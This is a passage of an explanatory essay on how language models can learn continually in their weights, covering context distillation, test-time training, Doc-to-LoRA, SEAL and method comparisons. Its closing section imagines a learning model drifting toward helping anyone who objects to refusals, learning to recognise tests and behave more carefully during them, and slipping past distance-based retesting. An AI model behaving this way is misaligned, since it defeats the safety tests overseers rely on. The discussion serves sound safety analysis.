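Suppose the text is the notice about the closed bridge, and the question is which way a lorry should go. With the notice, the model gives "bypass" a probability of 0.9 and "bridge" 0.1. Without it, the model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The errors are −0.7 for "bypass" and 0.7 for "bridge", so training raises "bypass" and lowers "bridge". The procedure repeats this for many questions about routes, deliveries and journey times. A single question wouldn't be enough, because the weight change might be right only for that question, just as Dherin and colleagues' ΔW was right only for the query it came from.

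An early experiment in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) moved a reasoning process into the weights this way. A small language model learned from 500 examples to add numbers by writing out the steps. The student then learned to give this teacher's final answer directly, and its accuracy without written steps rose from 0 to 94.7 per cent. This resembles the amplification that Byrnes suggested in 2021. However, addition is a narrow skill, and the researchers had to teach the model the written method first.

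Later versions differ in who writes the answers that the student trains on. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher has an expert's worked answer in its context. The student writes its own answer, and training corrects it token by token using the teacher's probabilities. This is meant to change the model only where its own behaviour needs changing. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42 per cent of problems alone and 100 per cent with the worked answers. Each worked answer was for the problem being solved, which makes the second figure less impressive, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them.

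The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the ordinarily fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

They reported that their method also learned new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a larger comparison did not support this in general. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs for *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, using two models, five tasks and 20 versions of self-distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most on most tasks but lost more general ability. For the same amount learned, most versions of self-distillation forgot less. These results are compatible with the theoretical analysis in *Learning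 without Overwriting* (2026), which found little difference between the two methods when a model learns only one task.

Two of Zuin and colleagues' tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. In one, all numbers were in base nine, though the questions didn't mention it. In the other, directions on a grid were rotated by 90 degrees. On these tasks, the student learned much more from answers the teacher had written than from corrections to its own, with almost no additional forgetting. This is probably because the student's own answers begin with the old rule, and the teacher's corrections are less informative once an answer has gone wrong. These results are relevant to Byrnes's and Ngo's question about false beliefs in the weights. Training can replace such a belief, at least for a narrow rule, but a method designed to stay close to the old model may be a poor way to do it.

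How much a model forgets also depends on which abilities the researchers test. *When Context Returns* (2026) trained a Llama model on medical questions with a teacher that corrected the model's own answers, the approach that is supposed to reduce forgetting. The model's accuracy on a separate safety task fell substantially during training. The paper proposes a modified method that preserved more of that accuracy.

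### From one fact to fifty

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, published in October 2026, tested context distillation on a much wider range of material. Their method works as follows:

1. The model receives a text, writes questions about situations in which the text would be useful, and answers them with the text still in its context.
2. The software freezes a copy of the model to act as the teacher. The teacher receives the text, the question and the answer, while the student receives only the question and the answer.
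3. Training adjusts a small number of new weights in the student's feed-forward parts. It reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and also the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's activations at every layer.
4. The software merges the new weights into the network, which then runs without the text.

The model writes its own training questions, so no person has to prepare examples. When the task is to act in a simulated environment, the questions come from the environment instead, and the model trains only on successful attempts.

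One version makes a low-rank change to the existing feed-forward matrices, as a LoRA adapter does. The other, called Structural, leaves those matrices unchanged and adds new units alongside them.

Zhang and colleagues measure success by how much of the text's benefit remains after they remove it. If a model scores 20 per cent without the text, 80 per cent with it and 74 per cent after training, it has recovered (74 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 90 per cent of the gain. They also measure how much of the original score the model keeps on questions that the text should not affect. The ranges in the table cover the two versions.

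| What the model had to absorb | Model | Gain recovered | Other performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 changed facts, one after another (Structural) | Qwen2.5-14B | 88.9% | 99.8% |
| Documentation for 15 new software packages, all at once | Qwen2.5-14B | 66–74% | 98–99% |
| Advice for a text game about household tasks | Qwen2.5-14B | 128–133% | about 88% |
| Instructions not to answer questions about certain subjects | GPT-OSS-20B | 97–100% | 76–83% |

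Of these examples, the software packages are the closest to learning from a manual. Their developers released them between November 2025 and February 2026, and the models had to use them in 150 programming problems with automatic tests. The household game shows that a model can end up doing better than it did with the text. This may be because it trained on successful games, which contain more than the written advice. In the last row, the change was not selective, because the model also got worse at answering questions about related subjects.

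The method did badly on a set of customer-service tasks. Before training, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 60.3 per cent of the time without the text and 64.7 per cent with it. After training, it scored 62.0 per cent with one version and 56.3 per cent with the other, which is below the original 60.3 per cent. The text had raised the score by only about four percentage points, so small differences matter a great deal here.

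The fifty facts give the most information about integration. After all the edits, the Structural version gave the new answer to a direct question 95.3 per cent of the time, but when a question required a further inference from the new fact, it was right only 49.4 per cent of the time. In the bridge example, such a model would nearly always answer that the bridge had closed but would often still send lorries over it. Forgetting was not the main reason, since accuracy on the inference questions was already only 52.4 per cent immediately after each edit. The other version did worse on these questions, at 30.7 per cent.

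There was also little material, and it was loosely connected. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 mutually compatible facts, totaling about 800 tokens. The documentation for all 15 packages was 5,152 tokens, less than a fiftieth of a 300,000-token textbook. No fact in the sequence depended on an earlier one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can build one idea on another.

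A deeper limit is that the teacher has to understand the text. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a memory failure, where the model can use a text but loses the benefit once the text is gone, from a capability failure, where the text doesn't help even when it is there. Cortex addresses only memory failures. If Byrnes is right that a model without linear algebra can't understand a textbook in its context window, the teacher's answers about eigenvectors will be wrong and the student will learn the same errors. But a model might understand the first chapter. After distillation, it would have vectors and matrices in its weights, and it might then understand the second chapter. Repeated often enough, this would build the tower of ideas that Byrnes described, with the model using its activations to understand each new level and its weights to keep the ones below, but none of these experiments tried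 it.

### Replaying old questions

Cortex relies heavily on replay, the usual remedy of mixing old material with new. Before each update, the software gives the current model the questions from earlier rounds and records its answers, then trains the student to keep giving those answers while it learns the new fact. The software needs to store only the questions, not the original texts. It also mixes in general questions with the original model's answers, to protect abilities unrelated to the edits.

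To measure the effect of replay, Zhang and colleagues removed the replayed questions but kept the general ones. They tracked the first 25 facts through 25 later edits. With replay, both versions still answered more than 96 per cent of questions about those facts correctly. Without it, the Structural version fell to 40.5 per cent and the other to 8.0 per cent.

This happened even though all the earlier weights were frozen during each update. The two-weight unit shows why freezing isn't enough. Suppose the software leaves (0.1, 0.2) untouched and adds a second unit with weights (0.05, 0.1), whose output is added to the first. The activation (2, 1) still gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, because the new unit adds 0.2.

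Replay works because there is often a set of weights that produces the right answers to both the old and the new questions. Training alternately on (1, 2) with target 1 and (2, 1) with target 0.4 moves the unit towards weights of about (−0.07, 0.53), which give both answers. In people, the hippocampus also relies on replay, as Byrnes described. But replay does not directly protect anything missing from the list of old questions.

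Context can also reduce the interference itself. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that in-context learning helps a model work out which task it is doing, so that training can target the weights more precisely. To illustrate, suppose the two-weight unit has a third input that identifies the task, with a weight that starts at zero. The two activations become (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2), and their overlap is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The same training step then raises the output for the first from 0.5 to 0.95 and leaves the second at 0.4.

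### Leaving the details in the prompt

Some information may not need to enter the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) suggests that the best candidates for distillation are instructions that would otherwise have to stay in the context window throughout deployment, such as safety prompts. Details that matter for only one task could remain as text.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) presents Fast-Slow Training, a method built around this division that alternates between two phases. In the fast phase, a second language model examines the results of earlier attempts and rewrites the instructions in the prompt, and the software keeps several of the best versions. In the slow phase, reinforcement learning updates the weights while the model works with those prompts. The prompts can hold details specific to a task, which leaves less to store in the weights.

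Fast-Slow Training was tested against reinforcement learning alone, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It reached the same accuracy in a third as many steps on predicting the output of computer code and on checking claims against several documents. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed 1.4 times as many steps. Fast-Slow Training also changed the model less, with up to 70 per cent less KL divergence from the original at the same level of performance.

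The smaller change seems to have left the model better able to learn a second task. When a model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning was then trained to check claims, its score fell to nearly zero and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics through Fast-Slow Training learned to check claims almost as well as a fresh model. This doesn't fit the trade-off that van de Ven and colleagues described, since less change to the weights accompanied more ability to learn.

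In a longer test, the researchers switched tasks every 200 steps without restarting, from checking claims to predicting code output to answering physics questions. Reinforcement learning alone worked on the first task, but on the second it raised accuracy only from 18.5 to a peak of 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8 per cent.

Part of the advantage comes from a better error signal. When a program only marks an answer right or wrong, the reward contains at most one bit of information, whereas written feedback can identify the step that failed. On an artificial puzzle about finding a path between two points, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone hardly ever succeeded in the first 250 or so steps, so it had almost no reward to learn from. With written feedback, the prompts improved enough for the model to begin succeeding after about 50 steps.

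These results support Shah's hope that general reasoning would go into the weights and most details would stay outside, but the right division depends on the task. On checking claims, the trained weights and improved prompts together solved 21.2 per cent of problems, compared with 11.6 per cent for the weights alone and 10.6 per cent for the prompts alone. On mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also tried to distil the prompts' gains into the weights, but a simple version of this method levelled off below the performance of the weights and prompts together.

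## Models that learn how to update their own weights

Context distillation and the other training methods described so far rely on update rules that people wrote. Ngo expected training to produce the update rule as well. Several working systems now learn part of the rule in advance. They differ in which part they learn, and most still use gradient descent to change the weights.

### Fast weights

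Since the 1980s, researchers have built networks with slow weights, which change only during training, and fast weights, which change in response to the current input. In a 1992 design by Schmidhuber, a network with slow weights computes the changes to the fast weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reviews this history and describes Schmidhuber's design as a major inspiration for recent work.

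A simple fast-weight layer stores a key k and a value v by adding the product vkᵀ to a matrix W. Suppose k is (1, 0) and v is 3. If W starts at zero, it becomes (3, 0), and multiplying it by the same key later gives back 3. But if the text then pairs this key with 5, the addition produces (8, 0), and the layer recalls 8, which was never right. A better rule looks up what W already returns and adds only the difference:

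W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

With η = 1, W becomes (5, 0) and the layer returns 5. This rule is gradient descent on half the squared error between Wk and v. It lets a new fact replace an old one in the fast weights, but it doesn't change a false belief in the slow weights.

Titans and Nested Learning, two recent designs, follow a similar construction. According to Tandon and colleagues, such layers usually replace W with a small network g, which learns during use to predict values from keys. For a token with vector x, the loss is

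‖g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

Training sets the matrices θ_K and θ_V in advance, and they determine what the layer is updated to store about each token. This is fairly close to Ngo's idea because the target of the gradient step is learned in training, although people wrote the step itself. When Tandon and colleagues tested a closely related method in a network of 760 million weights, it reduced the loss on ordinary text only slightly, from 2.827 to 2.818. Their own method reduced it to 2.805.

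*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes another system with several levels of memory that update at different rates. The levels that update less often keep information longer but adapt less.

### Starting weights that respond well to updates

Tandon and colleagues call their own method TTT-E2E, for end-to-end test-time training. It continues to train a transformer on the text it is processing. Attention in this network reaches back only about 8,000 tokens, so most information from earlier in a long document has to survive in the weights. The method works as follows:

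1. The network processes a chunk of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each next token.
2. The software averages the prediction errors over the chunk. The text itself supplies the right answers.
3. One step of gradient descent changes feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers. The attention weights and all the earlier layers stay as they were.
4. The network processes the next chunk with the changed weights.

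If Lᵢ is the average loss on chunk i, the update is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Each layer that changes also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the network learned in training.

Other researchers had already tried updating an ordinary trained network in this way. In a small test without attention, Tandon and colleagues found that this worked only slightly better than making no updates. Ordinary training adjusts weights to predict text well, but doesn't optimize them as a starting point for further training. TTT-E2E therefore adds an outer loop to training. For each document, the software makes all the updates it would make if the network were in use, and averages the losses along the way. It then adjusts the starting weights W₀ to lower this average. With the outer loop, the same small network did almost as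 well as one with full attention.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows why this matters. Its output is u × v, and only u can change during use. In half of all documents the right output is always 1, and in the other half it is always −1. Before the first chunk, the best guess is 0. The network outputs 0 when u = 0, whether v is 0 or 1, and ordinary training doesn't favour either value of v. But if the loss is half the squared error, its slope for u is the error times v, so u never changes when v is 0. If v is 1 and the right output is 1, the error is −1, and a step of size 1 raises u to 1, which makes every later prediction correct. The outer loop favours v = 1 because it also counts the losses after the update.

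The largest network had 3 billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, it predicted the text of books better than a transformer with full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. A network with the same short attention but no updates did worst of the designs compared, so the updates must carry useful information from further back. They don't account for the whole advantage, however, since the network was already better before its first update. This may be because its starting weights only had to suit the current chunk, and later updates could adapt them to later chunks.

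The network was bad at retaining exact details. It found a random identifier in 128,000 tokens of text 3 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a network with full attention. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because their method compresses the text. They compare the network to a student who has forgotten the words of a lecture but still benefits from what she understood. But their test scores don't show how much the network understood, because a network can also get better at predicting the next token by picking up an author's style or the names of characters.

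The method also updates on text the network has generated, once there is enough to fill a chunk. If the software samples this text from the network's own probabilities, the average update is zero, so it isn't clear what these updates add. Training is also slower than for an ordinary transformer, taking 3.4 times as long at 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most training.

When a new document begins, the software resets the changed weights to W₀, so the network keeps nothing it learned from the last one. Tandon and colleagues point out that one can also regard the network as recurrent, with the changed weights as its hidden state. On that description, the changed weights are a version of the large hidden state that Shah proposed. How long these numbers last and how well training has organised them then matter more than whether we call them weights or activations.

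TTT-E2E partly supports both Byrnes and Ngo. As Byrnes expected, people wrote the one-line update rule, but its effect depends on starting weights that came from training. Byrnes also doubted whether training could reward learning in a model that already knows a great deal. The outer loop partly addresses this doubt by rewarding any update that helps predict the rest of the same document, although that may be much easier than learning a new subject.

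### A second network that produces the update

*Doc-to-LoRA* trains a network with 309 million weights to turn a document into a LoRA adapter for a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Once trained, the network produces adapters without gradient descent. The training data is a large collection of documents with about ten questions each. For each document, the network produces an adapter, and training adjusts the network until the language model with the adapter answers the questions as it would with the document in its context window.

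When a new document arrives, the language model processes it once. The second network then takes the activations at each layer and produces two narrow matrices, A and B. The change to that layer's weights is

ΔW = αBA

where α is a scale set in training. This is very nearly the transfer Byrnes had asked for, since activations go in and a weight change comes out. Dherin and colleagues' ΔW was exact for only one query, whereas *Doc-to-LoRA* trains for an approximate change that works for many.

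Producing the adapter takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a small Gemma model with adapters achieved 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passages in its context window. The researchers also compared methods on 100 SQuAD passages:

| Method | Share of the in-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| *Doc-to-LoRA* | 86.6% | 0.1 seconds |
| Context distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
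| Context distillation on the actual test question | 98.8% | 9 seconds |

The last method isn't practical because it requires knowing the question in advance. *Doc-to-LoRA* probably does better than distillation on generated questions because its second network has already trained on questions about a huge number of other documents.

The second network was trained only on text, but it also worked with images. The researchers gave it activations from a model that processes images, and it produced an adapter that let a text-only model identify the subject of a picture from ten options 75 per cent of the time.

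This is the closest match to Ngo's prediction, because the rule that turns an experience into a weight change consists of 309 million learned parameters. But people chose what the rule should achieve, and the rule is in a separate network instead of developing inside the model.

An adapter can outlast the session if the software saves it. But *Doc-to-LoRA* always starts from the same fixed model, and it splits long documents into chunks, processes them separately, and then combines the resulting adapters. If it split a linear algebra textbook, the model would process the chapter on eigenvectors without having learned from the chapter on matrices, which would be a serious handicap in Byrnes's thought experiment.

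### Models that prepare their own training

A model can also learn to write its own training text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called SEAL. The model receives a passage and writes a list of its implications. SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on the list, then tests the updated model with questions about the passage, without the passage in its context window. It does this for five different lists per passage and trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

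Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7 per cent of the questions before any training. Fine-tuning on a passage itself raised this only to 33.5 per cent, and fine-tuning on implications the model had written without practice raised it to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of practice, each on 50 passages, the model's implications raised the score to 47.0 per cent, about the same as with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a text often needs rewriting before a model can learn well from it by gradient descent.

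In another test, the model chose how to train on visual puzzles, including how to vary the examples and how large each training step should be. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before reinforcement learning. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because this small model could solve them with the right settings.

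In SEAL, the model learns to prepare its own training material, and ordinary fine-tuning then updates its weights. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a later version could update its weights in the middle of reasoning, as Byrnes expected an AGI to do, but they didn't build one. When they made a series of updates with SEAL, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tried to reduce this forgetting by letting the model choose where to store new information. For each passage, the model names up to ten of its 28 layers. The software trains adapters in those layers and merges them into the weights permanently. The reward during practice is

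reward = score on the new passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

A larger λ puts more emphasis on remembering. At each practice step, the software tries ten choices of layers and keeps the update with the highest reward. The model also trains on these comparisons, so it can later choose layers without trying the alternatives.

Wang and colleagues then tested the method on 100 new passages in sequence. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly when the passages were not in its context window.

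| Method | Right after each passage | On earlier passages, after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Learned choice of layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Learned choice of layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty helped, but after studying all 100 passages the model still scored only 20.5 per cent on questions about them, compared with 28.2 per cent before it had studied any. With the learned choice of layers, the model retained hardly more than it did when always using the last ten. The main benefit was that it learned more from each passage.

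The method did better on long documents, which Wang and colleagues fed to the model in segments of 2,048 tokens. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, it scored 42.3 per cent without the text, compared with 38.0 per cent for the original model with the full text in context. On documents twice as long, the scores were 37.0 and 35.5 per cent. These differences are small given that the tests used only 40 and 20 documents, respectively.

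The table below compares the four systems.

| System | Learned in advance | What triggers an update | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | Starting weights | Every chunk of about 1,000 tokens | Feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers | Until the document ends |
| *Doc-to-LoRA* | A network that turns text into an adapter | A new document | An adapter | As long as the software keeps it |
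| SEAL | How to write training text | A new passage | An adapter | As long as the software keeps it |
| Self-Consolidating Language Models | Which layers to adapt | A new passage or segment | Up to ten layers | Permanently |

All four systems update when text arrives, and none of them decides whether the text is worth learning from. SEAL does influence what the model retains from a passage, by choosing which implications to write.

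### Twenty facts in a row

Wang and colleagues' passages differed in length and difficulty, which makes it hard to tell why the model forgot them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used single invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on twenty facts, one at a time, and merged each update into the weights before starting the next. They tested whether the model could both repeat a fact and use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

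When each fact came as the same statement in two formats, the model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. When each fact came with 24 varied examples, it correctly answered 46 per cent. With distillation on the same varied prompts, it correctly answered between 13 and 31 per cent.

O'Neill and colleagues then varied how they taught one original fact and how they taught ten later ones. The model still answered 44 to 48 per cent of questions about the original fact correctly when they taught the later facts with varied examples, but only 8 or 9 per cent when they used repeated statements. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. Repetitive training seems to do more damage to what the weights already hold.

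In 54 cases after repetitive training, the model failed every question about a fact. Yet in the typical case, the log probability it gave to a statement of the fact kept 69 per cent of the increase seen just after training. This suggests that some forgetting is a failure to use information that is still in the weights.

O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce interference between updates with a method that pushes each new adapter to respond to different directions in the activations than earlier adapters do. The adapters overlapped less, but accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7 per cent with the method and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

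*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tested a stricter separation by updating only a model's built-in memory for short sequences of tokens. Over seven tasks, this changed the model's internal representations two to four times less than LoRA did. But the model learned the new tasks less well, and the tasks interfered with each other inside the memory.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

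Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method on their own task. Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B using the same procedure. After each stage of training, they tested the model on the current, earlier and later stages to measure what it had forgotten and whether its training so far helped with later stages.

The methods fall into four families:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and improve written instructions. GEPA rewrites the prompt after examining past attempts, while ACE adds to and edits a playbook.
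- Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT train on correct answers. SDFT is a version of Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, here with the model from the previous stage as the teacher.
- GRPO and SDPO learn from the model's own attempts. GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at a question, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse attempts.
- Cartridges distils documents into a trained key-value cache. In-place TTT makes temporary changes to some weights for each input.

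The first test used three unrelated tasks, with 500 training examples each: choosing software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40 percentage points on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been confusion about formats.

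The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. A good method should learn the changes and leave everything else intact. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1 in the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by an average of 1.6 percentage points without losing stable ones.

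However, many edits to Wikipedia only change the formatting. Harrington and colleagues therefore made a cleaner version of the test, in which SDFT no longer damaged stable facts. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it did no harm but didn't learn the changes either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, up from a baseline of 0.17 for SDPO. These results still favour reinforcement learning, but they give much less support to the claim that self-distillation corrupts unrelated facts. The setup lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing at each stage. If the two sets don't overlap, the test doesn't directly measure whether a model learned the facts it trained on.

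In the third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went through 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent, and Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent. GRPO and both prompting methods got worse on future years, probably because they learned from patterns that were partly chance. But each year had only 50 test reports. When only one future year is left to test on, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so 62 per cent is not far from what guessing would give.

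| Method | Unrelated tasks | Changed facts | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Large gains, mostly lost in the next stage | Largest gain, with losses on stable facts | Worse on future years |
| ACE | Similar, slightly more stable | Similar, but smaller | Better on past years only |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | At least one score ended below its start | No effect in the cleaner test | Near chance |
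| SDFT | All scores ended at or above their start | No effect in the cleaner test | Better on future years |
| GRPO | At least one score ended below its start | Largest overall gain in the cleaner test | Worse on past and future years |
| SDPO | Kept its gains in finance and biology | Small gain in the cleaner test | Held up on future years |
| Cartridges | Little or no gain | No gain on average | Steady at 55–58% |
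| In-place TTT | Little or no gain | Little effect | 46.9% on average |

The fourth test used chains of connected actions in web applications. One Gmail task was to create a label, rename it, and apply it to a particular email. Harrington and colleagues tried only two methods. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0 per cent, but that model learned from a larger model's successful attempts, not from its own experience. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7 per cent of the time.

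Harrington and colleagues conclude that continual learning isn't a single ability, since different kinds of change require different updates. SDFT, for example, pulls the model towards its previous answers, which helps when those answers are still right and hinders learning when they have become wrong. The ranking of methods is less certain. The comparison used one model with its reasoning mode off, and the methods that train all the weights got only about 16 updates per stage. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have done badly partly because it barely trained. It used a smaller step size than the other methods, since the usual one made the model collapse.

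### Later ideas that depend on earlier ones

Byrnes thinks changing the weights is necessary but not enough. A system would also have to form new ways of understanding a subject and keep building on them for years without people supplying the ideas.

None of these experiments shows a model learning an idea that makes sense only because an earlier update put another idea in its weights. TTT-E2E comes closest in the number of connected updates, with about 128 in a long book. Later pages do depend on earlier ones, but a reader can follow a novel with concepts she already has, and the network starts afresh with the next document. Wang and colleagues' long documents have the same limitation, with at most 32 segments each. The passages in the SEAL experiments are independent of each other, as are O'Neill and colleagues' twenty facts. In the Gmail test, later steps depend on earlier ones only because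 the mailbox has changed.

It is also hard to predict from these experiments how such a test would go. A list of facts is still useful if a model forgets half of it, while a tower of ideas may not be. If an idea depended on nine others, and the model could use each of them with a probability of 46 per cent, it could use all nine less than 0.1 per cent of the time:

0.46⁹ ≈ 0.0009

This assumes that the model forgets each idea independently. In a real subject, later lessons use earlier ones. Nobody can study eigenvectors without using matrices, so training on the eigenvector chapter would act as replay for the matrix chapter. Unrelated facts get no such practice, so the twenty-fact experiment could underestimate how much of a connected subject the model would retain.

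### Testing a model that keeps changing

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale, and argued that this was still fairly far off by the standards of AI. It also noted that companies reveal little about how often they update their models, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. A statement from January can't establish whether, by December, a leading laboratory had deployed a model that learns through use. The unreplicated preprint that The Rio Times reported on isn't evidence that one had.

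Such a deployment would undermine the usual safety tests, because a model that learns from its users may no longer have the weights that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the model learns from whether users are satisfied, it may gradually become more willing to help anyone who objects, even if nobody attacks it. It could also learn about software vulnerabilities from legitimate conversations with researchers, or learn to recognise tests and be more careful during them.

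These cases are imagined, but training can affect safety even when the new material is unrelated to it. The Llama model trained on medical questions also got worse at a separate safety task. O'Neill and colleagues' results also suggest that a tester who asks about a dangerous technique and gets wrong answers might conclude that the model has forgotten it when much of the information is still in the weights.

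One proposed remedy is to retest a model whenever it has moved a certain distance from the version that passed. Whether this works depends on how developers measure the distance. Suppose the updates leave the model's answers to 9,999 of 10,000 requests unchanged, but turn a refusal into dangerous help on the last one, where the KL divergence is 5. The average divergence is only 0.0005, which would look harmless beside the 0.68 that Shenfeld and colleagues measured for self-distillation.

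Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a part of the network that never changes. TTT-E2E already has fixed feed-forward parts beside the ones it updates, and a separate memory would allow a similar division. But keeping some weights fixed doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays the same, as the forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' model showed.

A model that is tested continuously might learn from the tests. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. That would work for a single model that changes slowly, but if each user's model learned separately, there would be far too many versions to test thoroughly.

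It would also matter where the software stores the changes. If they are in a separate adapter, a developer can remove it and return to exactly the weights that passed the test. If the software has merged them into the main weights, the developer has to restore an older copy, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since.
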